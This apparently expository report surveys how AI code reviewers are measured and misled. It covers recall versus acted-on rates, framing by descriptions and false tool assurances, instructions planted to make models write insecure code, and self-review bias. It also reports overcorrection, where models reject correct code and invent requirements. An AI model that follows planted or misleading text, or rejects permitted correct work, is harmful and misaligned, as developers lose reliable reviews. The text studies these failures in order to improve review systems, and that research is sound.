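Companies rarely know which bugs their reviewers missed, so they tend to measure how developers respond to the comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. Of the reviewer's comments, 52.7% led to code changes, and over 80% of reactions to them were positive. The share that led to changes was 46% on pull requests written by Codex and 53% on those written by people. Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect, and that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool.

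These figures suggest that developers find the comments worth reading, though an engineer who ignores a wrong finding may not bother to mark it incorrect. They don't measure recall, because a missed bug produces no comment to act on, dismiss or mark incorrect. The refund review above would have an acted-on rate of 100% despite missing the defect.

Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall in one experiment, but only on problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The test excluded any bug the earlier version missed, so it might not reveal a weakness that both versions share.

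OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall on purpose, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want the expected value of a finding to be positive:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The C terms are the time a correct finding saves, the time it takes to check, and the extra time a false alarm wastes. If checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, a minor bug that would take up 20 minutes later is worth reporting only if the finding is more than 50% likely to be correct. For a bug that would take up 1,000 minutes, 1.5% is enough. By this formula, a reviewer should report even faint suspicions of serious bugs. A team that instead tunes its reviewer for a high acted-on rate will suppress them, because most faint suspicions are wrong and lead to no change.

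The acted-on rate can also influence which problems a product looks for. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* says the company's tool targets the issues developers most often act on, and lists readability before bugs. Developers presumably act on readability comments partly because renaming a variable takes seconds. In an account of how it filters comments, Atlassian says keeping only certain categories improved precision "albeit giving up recall."

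Independent measurement doesn't remove the problem if it relies on the same signal. According to Qodo, Martian's Code Review Bench combines a fixed test of 50 pull requests and 173 reference comments with an online analysis of what developers do. Greptile explains that Martian measures precision as the share of a tool's suggestions that match changes the developer made after review, and recall as the share of the developer's post-review fixes that the tool had already identified.

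Recall in this sense can be high even when the tool misses most of the bugs. If a pull request has four bugs and the tool reports one, which the developer fixes before merging, recall is 100% although three bugs remain. The tool's comment may also have prompted the fix, in which case the tool helped create the ground truth used to score it.

Vendors nevertheless present the figure as bug detection. In *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, a Japanese post for CodeRabbit, Nakatsugawa (2026) reports that the company's tool came first on Martian's leaderboard, with an F1 of 51.2% and the highest recall. The post says the recall result means that CodeRabbit finds more real bugs than any other tool. A reviewer could also get the highest recall by prompting more small edits.

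### Where agents lose the bug

To find the point at which agents miss a bug, Yang and colleagues compared the file containing each CRBugBench bug with the files the agent opened and the files its review discussed. They tested six frontier models, from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Stage reached | Six models together | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the faulty file | 95.6% | not given |
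| Reported something about that file | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| Identified the bug | 56.2% | 75% |

Across the six models, 43.8% of runs missed the bug. In about a tenth of those, the agent never opened the faulty file. In about a third, it opened the file but reported nothing about it. In more than half, it reported something about the file but not the bug. For Opus 5, these wrong or irrelevant diagnoses made up about two thirds of the misses.

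Such misses are especially misleading because a sensible comment on the refund file looks like evidence that the agent checked the refund code and found nothing worse. On one task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the buggy line as its standard of correctness and focused on auditing other parts of the file. In a few other cases, the change's description or comments misled the agents.

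Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail at diagnosis rather than at finding the right code. This is probably mostly right, but the analysis counts files, not lines. An agent that opened a file of several thousand lines may have read the wrong function, so some apparent failures of diagnosis could be failures to read the relevant lines.

The analysis also doesn't show whether an agent that reported nothing missed the bug or noticed it and left it out. The standard prompt encourages agents to report only important findings. With the more comprehensive prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall@10 rose from 66.6% to 74.2% on bugs people found before merge, and from 51.8% to 57.8% on those found after. Sol used fewer input tokens than with the standard prompt, so the improvement probably didn't come from reading more code. Sol may have thought longer about what it had read, or reported suspicions it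 would otherwise have dropped.

Agents seldom ran the code to test a suspicion. They spent 75% of their turns (a turn is one step in which the agent acts) reading files and searching, and only about 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and Sol in 6.9%. Opus 5's runs were also longer, with a median of 35 turns compared with 17 for Sol, so a typical Opus 5 review ran code about three times and a typical Sol review about once.

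Running code sometimes settled a question that reading couldn't. On a task from GitExtensions, a desktop program for managing code, Opus 5 installed the development kit and built a small test project, which proved that a library file was missing from the published program. Yang and colleagues give this as an example of a bug that other models missed, not as a measured effect of running code. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could both access the whole repository and run code. They added both abilities at once, so it is unclear how much running code contributed.

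Checking each statement in a review may not reveal a defect that the review missed. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had the model deepseek-chat audit 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. The model judged only 10 pairs correctly, although its statements about particular pieces of code were almost always true. Its errors came from omissions and from misjudging what the facts implied. The experiment was small and preliminary, and the researchers judged the statements by reading the answers. But in a separate test of predicting program output, they checked 337 of the model's claims about program structure and found no errors.

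### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A reviewer can also reject a faulty change and be mistaken about what is wrong with it. Take a function that should return the average of a list:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / (len(values) - 1)
```

A function meant to average a list of numbers divides by the list's length minus 1 instead of by its length. A reviewer correctly rejects it because it crashes on a list with one element. The author adds a special case for one-element lists, and the reviewer approves the new version, which still returns 6 instead of 3 as the average of 2 and 4. This review would count as a success in a test that scores only the first verdict, or in one that checks whether the author acted on the comment.

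Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python functions met their written requirements. Whenever a model correctly rejected a faulty function, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with the known fault. The explanations described the right symptom, such as wrong output or a crash, in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks, but identified the right type of fault in only 38% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the type of fault most often on two of the three sets, at 65% and 75%.

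The high symptom scores are not very impressive, since "this returns the wrong answer" is a safe guess about most faulty functions. But the low scores for the type of fault probably exaggerate the problem. In the paper's example, a function for counting digits loops until the number equals 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation is that the loop stops too early and should continue until the number reaches 0, which is all a developer needs to fix it. The explanation still counts as a mismatch because the model labeled the fault as missing logic, while the official label is a misused value.

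Accuracy also varied with the type of fault. Explanations were right for 81% of the functions with missing logic, but wrong for 55% of those with unnecessary logic and 46% of those with a misused operator. Models may favour missing logic as an explanation, which would inflate their accuracy on functions where logic is missing.

### Warnings that would fit any code

Some comments can't be wrong because they hardly say anything. In the next function, `percent` arrives as 20 for a discount of 20%:

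```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent
```

Suppose a function applies a percentage discount but fails to divide the percentage by 100, and a reviewer suggests that the author validate the inputs and consider edge cases. The advice sounds reasonable, and the author may even add a check for negative prices in response. But the same comment would fit a correct function equally well, so it doesn't indicate whether the bug is there. A more informative reviewer would report that a price of 50 with a discount of 20 gives −950.

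Jin and Chen took 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code and sorted them by main reason. In 48.2%, the model claimed a general logic error, often without naming any input for which the code would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% claimed a boundary error, such as using "less than" where "less than or equal" was needed, and 11.7% misread the requirement. Complaints about style and speed were rare.

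An auditor can detect empty warnings by having the system review both a faulty change and its repaired version, then comparing the comments. In the security test described earlier, the number of findings hardly fell after the repair, though some of the remaining ones may have been real problems unrelated to the repaired flaw.

### Confident rejection of correct code

A reviewer that is determined to find a fault can find one in correct code:

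```python
def largest(values):
    """Return the largest number in a non-empty list."""
    best = values[0]
    for v in values[1:]:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

The reviewer rejects the function because it crashes on an empty list. It does crash, but the description rules out empty lists, so the function does what it should.

Jin and Chen call this tendency overcorrection. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct solution to each task with a faulty one. The models judged the code without running it, under one prompt that asked only for yes or no, a second that also asked for an explanation, and a third that asked for both and for a corrected version whenever the answer was no. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval solutions that each model rejected.

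| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects on how often models wrongly rejected correct solutions, and the rate fell for two of the models. Asking for both an explanation and a fix raised the rate above that of the yes-or-no prompt for every model on all three collections. GPT-4o changed most. On MBPP, it wrongly rejected 184 correct solutions under the yes-or-no prompt and 451 when asked for both an explanation and a fix.

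GPT-4o also became less likely to accept faulty code. On HumanEval it accepted 2.4% of the faulty solutions under the simplest prompt and none under the fullest. This is an improvement for a team that cares only about keeping bugs out, but each rejection became much less informative. If 10% of submitted functions are faulty, a function that GPT-4o rejects with a bare "no" has about a 29% chance of being faulty. That chance falls to about 13% when the "no" comes with an explanation and a proposed fix.

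The smaller differences in the table may be noise. In a later experiment that reused the fullest prompt, Jin and Chen report HumanEval rates of 46.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.0% for Gemini. Gemini's increase disappears if the 25.0% figure is used. GPT-4o's increase is far too large to be explained by noise.

Verdicts also sometimes contradicted their explanations. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found 61 contradictions in its own answers, and in 93% of them it had rejected the code while explaining that the code was fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 147, and in 88% of those it had accepted the code while describing a defect. Someone who read only Gemini's verdicts in those cases would have missed the warnings, though the warnings might have been mistaken.

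Running the code helped much more than asking for explanations. Jin and Chen ran both the original function and the model's proposed fix against tests, and overturned rejections that the results didn't support. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the tests included the benchmark's own reference tests, and a real pull request rarely comes with tests that good.

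The study doesn't establish how much current review agents overcorrect. Most of its models were old by the time it appeared in March 2026, and they judged small isolated functions rather than changes to a large project. Trębacz and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it had only a default prompt and the diff. Special training and access to the repository reduced the false alarms. Commercial reviewers tuned in this way probably reject correct code less often than GPT-4o did, but they may also leave more real bugs unreported.

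### Which surface features track detection

CRBugBench recorded the length of each model's reviews as well as its recall. These figures are for bugs that people found before merge.

| Model | Findings per review | Words per review | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.8 | 1,080 | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.7 | 610 | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.7 | 690 | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8 | 320 | 63.9% |
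| GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 280 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.7 | 540 | 54.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6 | 440 | 43.0% |

The length of a review is a poor guide to how many bugs it catches. Sonnet 5 wrote more than twice as much as Luna and found practically the same share of bugs. GPT-5-mini wrote almost twice as much as GPT-5.5 and found fewer bugs. Opus 5 wrote the most and found the most bugs, but it also reported about twice as many findings as any other model in the table.

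**The number of findings** is a somewhat better guide to detection, but only on average. With the comprehensive prompt, longer lists came with higher recall, except for Opus 5. The count explains little of the difference between models, since five of the seven report 2.6 to 2.8 findings per review but their recall ranges from 43% to 70%.

A review with many findings may be more likely to have missed a given bug than a review with few. Anthropic's tool averages 7.5 issues on pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 on those with fewer than 50. A long list may therefore mean only that the change was large, and agents are more likely to miss a given bug in a large change.

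The order of findings is informative. Across the models, 89% of the known bugs that reviews identified appeared in the first three findings, partly because most reviews had only two or three. Opus 5 listed about six, and more than 80% of the known bugs in its top ten findings were in the top three, compared with roughly half if the order were random. The order helps a developer decide what to read first, but it can't show whether the review missed something.

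Detail in a review has not been shown to help in general. Explanations and proposed fixes made GPT-4o stricter but did not make its rejections more reliable. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat work through a checklist of safety conditions from a code-analysis tool, it judged 5 or 6 of 30 pairs correctly, down from 10, because it declared more functions safe after completing the list. A concrete input that makes the code fail is more useful detail, because the reader can try it.

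The evidence on tone is only indirect. In *A dataset for identifying actionable feedback in collaborative software development*, Meyers, Munaiah and colleagues studied more than one million human reviews from Google's Chromium browser project. They trained a classifier to predict which comments colleagues would act on, and it reached an AUC of 0.85. Given one comment that led to action and one that didn't, it would rank the first higher 85% of the time. The study drew on the language of the comments, so wording seems related to whether people respond, but it did not measure which bugs the reviewers missed. Nobody appears to have compared an AI reviewer's tone with its detection rate, so there is currently no good reason to trust a confident review more than a hesitant one.

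## How descriptions and prior tool results sway the verdict

A review agent usually receives the diff with some surrounding text, such as the description, the author's name or the results of automatic checks. A framing effect occurs when different surrounding text changes the verdict on the same code, even though the difference has no bearing on whether the code works. Authors' names, the wording of the task, earlier test results and telling a model that it wrote the code itself can all have this effect.

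### When the text should change the verdict

The discount function in the previous section returned `price - price * percent`, which is correct if a 20% discount is passed as 0.2 but wrong if it is passed as 20. The code doesn't show which format is used, so a reviewer that learns the format from the description should change its verdict. But if the description adds only that a senior engineer wrote the function, a reviewer that switches to approving it has responded to framing, because the function still returns the same price.

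An author's record is a harder case, because it can be real evidence. If new developers at a company introduce more bugs, a reviewer has some reason to flag their code on weaker grounds. But a team usually wants a review to add evidence from the code. If the reviewer and the person merging the change both factor in the author's reputation, it gets counted twice.

### Flagging less often and telling less apart

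A reassuring description can lower the detection rate in two ways. It can make the reviewer less willing to flag anything, or it can make the reviewer worse at telling bad changes from clean ones. Signal detection theory separates the two by assuming that a reviewer has some level of suspicion about each change and flags those above a threshold. The sensitivity index d′ measures how far apart the bad and clean changes are on that scale, wherever the threshold lies:

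d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of bad changes that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of clean changes that it flags. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(80%) is 0.84. Shares equally far below 50% give the same values with a minus sign, so z(40%) is -0.25.

Suppose a reviewer detects 80% of bad changes and raises false alarms on 40% of clean ones. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. With a reassuring description, detection falls to 60% and false alarms fall to 20%. d′ is still about 1.1, since 0.25 − (−0.84) gives the same result, so the description has moved only the threshold. If detection had fallen to 60% while false alarms stayed at 40%, d′ would have dropped to 0.5. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of changes are bad.

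| | Bad changes flagged | Clean changes flagged | d′ | Chance that an approved change is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 3.6% |
| Threshold moved | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 5.3% |
| Discrimination lost | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 6.9% |

A moved threshold raises the risk that remains after an approval from 3.6% to 5.3%, but it is easier to repair than a loss of discrimination. A team can ask the reviewer to flag more readily, which restores the old detection rate and the old false-alarm rate. If the reviewer has become worse at telling faulty code from sound code, the same request produces more false alarms than before. A test that contains only faulty code can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, F.

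### Authors, instructions and earlier verdicts

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of framing in code review. It tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, the repaired version of each, and 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python functions. The code stayed the same while a sentence in the prompt changed. In one comparison, the sentence credited the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired graduate. In another, it stressed either delays from false alarms or the damage from a missed vulnerability. In the third, it reported that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.

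The table shows the detection rate for C and C++ with the alarming sentence minus the rate with the reassuring one, in percentage points.

| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
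| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Only the sentence about stakes moved every model in the expected direction. Compared with a neutral prompt, mentioning the delays from false alarms cut detection by 25 points on average, while mentioning a security breach left it about the same. A team that adds a similar sentence to its review instructions to reduce false alarms could lose far more detections than it expects.

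The commercial models responded much less to the author's identity than the open ones did. Claude's figure of −0.7 somewhat understates the effect, because the author's identity changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. For Llama 3.3, even a reputation unrelated to security made a large difference. Its detection rate was 46 points higher when the supposed author was a newcomer known for inefficient code than when the author was an established contributor known for fast code.

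The author's identity shifted detection by 17 points on average for bugs that require reasoning about the program's state, such as division by zero, and by 9 points for bugs with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that framing changes how likely a model is to flag code but doesn't improve its ability to find vulnerabilities. Across all the C and C++ comparisons, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. For example, when the prompt credited the code to a security engineer, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed under both the neutral prompt and the one naming a graduate. It identified the actual fault in only two of them and was clearly wrong about five.

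The result doesn't show that discrimination is unaffected by framing, because these models could barely discriminate to begin with. With equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, their precision stayed between 49% and 55%, and flagging at random would give 50%. A model that can hardly tell a function from its repaired version will change its verdict on both together, whatever the prompt contains. The models also judged single functions without tools and could use at most ten words to explain a verdict. A review agent that investigates a whole repository might resist the cues better, or it might discriminate better at first and then get worse when the cues are added.

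### Assurances and alarms from analysis tools

Static-analysis tools examine code without running it, and many teams pass their results to an AI reviewer. The main experiment in Liu and Gao's October 2026 paper tested whether models check these results before relying on them. The whole study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions and 11 model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

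The researchers wrote an analyser that lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one, and any missing checks. They then falsified some of its notes. For example, a vulnerable function might come with a note that line 12 checks for a negative index, when line 12 only returns an error code. A repaired function might come with a note that a check is missing when it is there. A model could detect either error by reading the function. The researchers compared the verdicts models gave with false notes to those they gave with true notes about the same operations.

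False assurances made the reviews less accurate, but false alarms mostly did not. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. It correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. A false alarm about a missing check seems to have directed the model to the relevant line, where it found the check.

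To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. After seeing results from four configurations, the researchers wrote down a prediction that A would be positive and tested it on seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean of A was 0.16 after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances lowered detection by 19 points in both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

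The models' written answers suggest that they didn't check the assurances. By an automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances in its reviews. When asked in a separate call to check every claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually refute a false assurance, but seldom tried to during the review.

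The measured harm from false assurances depends on what they are compared with. True notes on a vulnerable function can point out the missing check, so replacing them with a false assurance also removes a correct warning. For deepseek-chat, relevant true notes raised detection by about 6 points over no notes, though that gain could be due to chance. False assurances therefore probably lowered detection by less than 11 points compared with a review that had no tool results.

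In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" increased false alarms in most models. This is probably because a bare label gives a model nothing specific to verify, whereas Liu and Gao's alarms named an operation and a missing check. A team that gives a reviewer tool results should therefore prefer specific warnings to a general "failed" and be most careful with any result that amounts to "passed".

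Checking the claims in a separate call and showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicts worked better than leaving out the assurances. Leaving them out didn't improve detection where the assurances had been false, and it lowered detection by 10 points where the notes had been true. On 300 new pairs, the separate check raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% could have been chance. The check also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so a team shouldn't let it delete warnings automatically.

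### A contrary result

Liu and Gao also cite a study in which misleading comments had almost no effect. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short vulnerable programs, with and without comments that falsely described the code as safe. Adding the comments lowered the detection rate from 95% to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 93% to 92% for GPT-5.2, and from 72% to 71% for Llama 3.3. No model's change was statistically significant.

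The result may be partly due to easy bugs. Each program was 15 to 60 lines long, and standard static-analysis tools could find every vulnerability. The strongest models had little room to change, and Shahriar and colleagues' evidence suggests that framing has the least effect on recognisable bugs. With 100 programs, a five-point loss would also not have been statistically significant.

But easy bugs don't explain the result for Llama 3.3, which missed more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities and was one of the most suggestible models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. The placement of the false claims could matter. Thornton put them in the code under review, while the other two studies put theirs in the request, where a model has more reason to accept them. This is only a guess, because no experiment has yet moved the same claim from one place to the other. Llama's average also hides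 changes in individual results. With comments, it missed 12 vulnerabilities that it had caught without them and caught 11 that it had missed. Some of those results would probably have changed on a second run without comments too.

Thornton's result is good evidence that a false comment doesn't usually stop a strong model from finding a familiar vulnerability. It doesn't extend to every bug or every kind of text, and other researchers have shown that deliberately misleading descriptions can get known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers.

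### Misleading text in ordinary pull requests

Nobody has to intend a deception for a description to mislead. Developers describe what they meant to write, and when the code has a bug, the description is wrong in exactly the place that matters. Here is an invented example:

```python
# Refund only paid orders that we haven't refunded yet
if order.paid or not order.refunded:
    refund(order)
```

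The condition should use `and`. As written, the code refunds a paid order again every time it runs. A reviewer that reads the comment and then skims the condition may see what the comment led it to expect. But the comment also makes the bug easier to prove, because it states the rule the code breaks.

In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A code comment and the pull request's description both described behaviour that the code failed to implement. Every model had the information needed to notice the mismatch but accepted the faulty condition, treating the stated intention as evidence that the code fulfilled it.

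In the Elasticsearch case described earlier, the misleading text was the faulty line itself, which Claude Opus 5 used as its standard of correctness. As with a false assurance, the model assumed one part of the material was correct and checked other parts instead.

Yang and colleagues found these cases by reading 20 tasks on which the agents' results differed, and they report misleading text in only a few. The cases show that such text can affect even strong agents that can search a whole repository, but not how often it causes them to miss a bug. Every agent saw the title and description, so CRBugBench can't show how many bugs the agents would have caught without that text.

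### Reviewing the code before its description

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to trust the surrounding text, but the results are inconsistent. When Shahriar and colleagues paired vulnerable functions with misleading text, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 45% of the vulnerabilities it had detected earlier, and a strongly worded warning cut that to 6%. The same warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 16% to 25%. Liu and Gao found an instruction that raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but they measured this on the same functions they had used to choose the instruction. On new functions, the gain shrank to 7 points and could have been due to chance.

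A more thorough remedy is to hide the description at first. The reviewer reads the code, writes down what it does and lists any problems. It then gets the description and looks for differences between what the code does and what the author intended. In the refund example, if the comment were hidden too, the reviewer would have to work out from the condition that the code refunds every paid order. When it then saw the comment, it would be unlikely to miss the contradiction.

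Liu and Gao ran the closest test of this order, using tool notes instead of descriptions. They had deepseek-chat judge each function without the notes and then reconsider with them. When the notes gave false assurances, this improved detection by only about 5 points, less than checking the claims separately did. A model can evidently still abandon its own verdict when it sees reassuring text, so the second step should require a reason from the code before it drops any finding from the first.

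Hiding the description permanently would lose too much, because the reviewer could no longer tell whether the discount function was right or whether a change met the requirements in its linked issue. The reviewer would probably also raise more false alarms, for example about a deleted check that, according to the description, has moved to another file. Without stated requirements, a reviewer has to guess at all of them, and even with them, Jin and Chen's models invented requirements in 14% of their explanations for rejecting correct code.

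The evidence on removing comments is less clear than Thornton suggests. He advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when he removed them. But he had earlier treated the same gap as statistically insignificant, when misleading comments appeared to help the model. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 92% to 96% without comments.

He also ran reviews with and without comments and counted a bug as found if either run reported it, which recovered 20 of 57 earlier misses. But combining two reviews this way can only add findings, and he didn't measure false alarms, so the gain may just reflect a lower threshold for reporting bugs. A team that does both runs can at least compare them when it wants to check a particular review.

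An agent may also find the description even if the prompt leaves it out. Yang and colleagues report that agents usually begin by looking at the diff and the project's history. In an ordinary repository, that history includes commit messages, which often repeat the description, so hiding it would require giving the agent a copy of the code without those messages. Even then, the agent could make the Elasticsearch mistake, because the line that misled it was in the code under review. A test that runs the faulty line would be a better safeguard against that mistake, provided its expected result comes from the requirements and not the existing code.

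## When a model reviews its own code

In many companies, the AI system that reviews a change also wrote it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review as a separate product and benefits if self-review looks common and risky. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so self-review is often not the only check.

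Self-review can go wrong in several ways, each supported by different evidence. Suppose a model writes a refund function that treats an amount in cents as an amount in euros. If the model prefers this function to an equally flawed one by another model, it shows self-preference. If it rates the function 8 out of 10 when the conversation presents it as the model's own work, but 5 when a user pastes it into a new conversation, it shows self-attribution bias. The model may also approve the function because it makes the same mistake about the units again. In that case the author and the reviewer share a blind spot, and starting a new conversation won't help.

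### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's rating of a patch depends on where the patch appears. They took problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests, and kept those that a weaker model had failed to solve. A model wrote a patch for each issue, and the tests determined whether the patch worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline, a user presented the patch in a fresh conversation without naming its author. In the other two set-ups, the model either rated a patch in its own previous turn or wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

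The researchers summarised the ratings with AUROC, another name for the AUC described earlier. Here it is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a faulty one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(r_working > r_faulty) + ½ P(r_working = r_faulty)

The AUROC measures how well the model's ratings separate working patches from faulty ones, where 0.5 means the ratings are unrelated to correctness and 1 means perfect separation. It was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it. Out of 100 pairs of a working and a faulty patch, the ratings put about one pair in the wrong order in the fresh conversation and about 11 in the single reply.

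The fall came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches, the ones a reviewer needs to stop. In a related experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in a repository's comments, and kept only the patches in which the model followed them. In one set-up, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

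Stating authorship outright had little effect. In fresh conversations, the researchers told each model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across these conditions. So this bias differs from the framing effects in the previous section, where a sentence about the author could change the verdict. The researchers didn't test whether telling a model that it didn't write the patch helps when the patch is still in the model's own turn. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently help.

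The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation and present the patch as a user's input. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. Review products that start a separate run when a pull request opens probably avoid most of the bias already. The bias matters more when a coding agent finishes a task and is then asked "is this correct?" in the same session.

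We don't know how large the effect is in real reviews. An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, accepted 45% of the deceptive Django patches described earlier. The faulty SWE-bench patches were therefore probably easy to recognise, and the bias could be larger or smaller for subtle bugs. The researchers tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, and did not test long sessions with many turns.

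### Why tests on fixed examples overstate self-review

A company might test self-review by collecting patches with known verdicts and placing each in the model's previous turn, as if the model had written it. When Khullar and colleagues did this with patches from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 wherever the patch appeared. That result would lead the company to expect a nearly perfect reviewer, but the AUROC was only 0.92 or 0.89 when the model rated patches it had written itself.

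The error can also affect the rule for merging. Suppose that in the fixed test, the model rates two working patches 7 and 9, and three faulty ones 2, 4 and 6. The company decides to merge anything rated 7 or higher, which would make no mistakes in the test. In use, the model rates three of its own faulty patches 3, 6 and 8, and the company merges the one rated 8.

The paper doesn't make clear which model produced these AUROC figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, part of the gap between own and fixed patches may come from the change of rater. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 on a model's own patches doesn't depend on that comparison. In a separate comparison of many pairs of models, the bias was also strongest when the author and rater were the same model.

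*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found much less benefit from a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and in separate sessions planted five errors in each. Its reviews had an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the text. The difference was not significant. But the model had planted the errors on purpose and in another session, so it was not judging mistakes it had just made. This makes the test similar to one on fixed examples, where Khullar and colleagues' results would also predict little effect.

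In Song's study, asking for a second review in the same session produced an F1 of 21.7%, significantly lower than a review in a fresh session. A developer who types "check again" may therefore get a less accurate review than one who starts a new session.

### Preferring one's own code or preferring documentation

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether models prefer their own code when nobody names its author. Two models solved the same short Python problems, and each judged which of the two solutions was better. A third model judged the same pairs. This comparison is necessary because a model may choose its own solution simply because it is better. Self-preference is the difference between the judges:

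Δ = P(X's solution chosen | X judges) − P(X's solution chosen | neutral model judges)

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs. The neutral judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose Haiku's in 63.4%, a difference of 11.8 percentage points. This was the only clear case of self-preference in the four pairings. DeepSeek-V3 mostly preferred the other model's code.

Much of Haiku's preference for its own code seems to be a preference for documented code. Haiku put a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, in 98% of its solutions. When only one solution in a pair had a docstring, Haiku picked that one 84% of the time. When it judged code by two other models, it still picked the documented solution 76% of the time. Haiku showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also documented.

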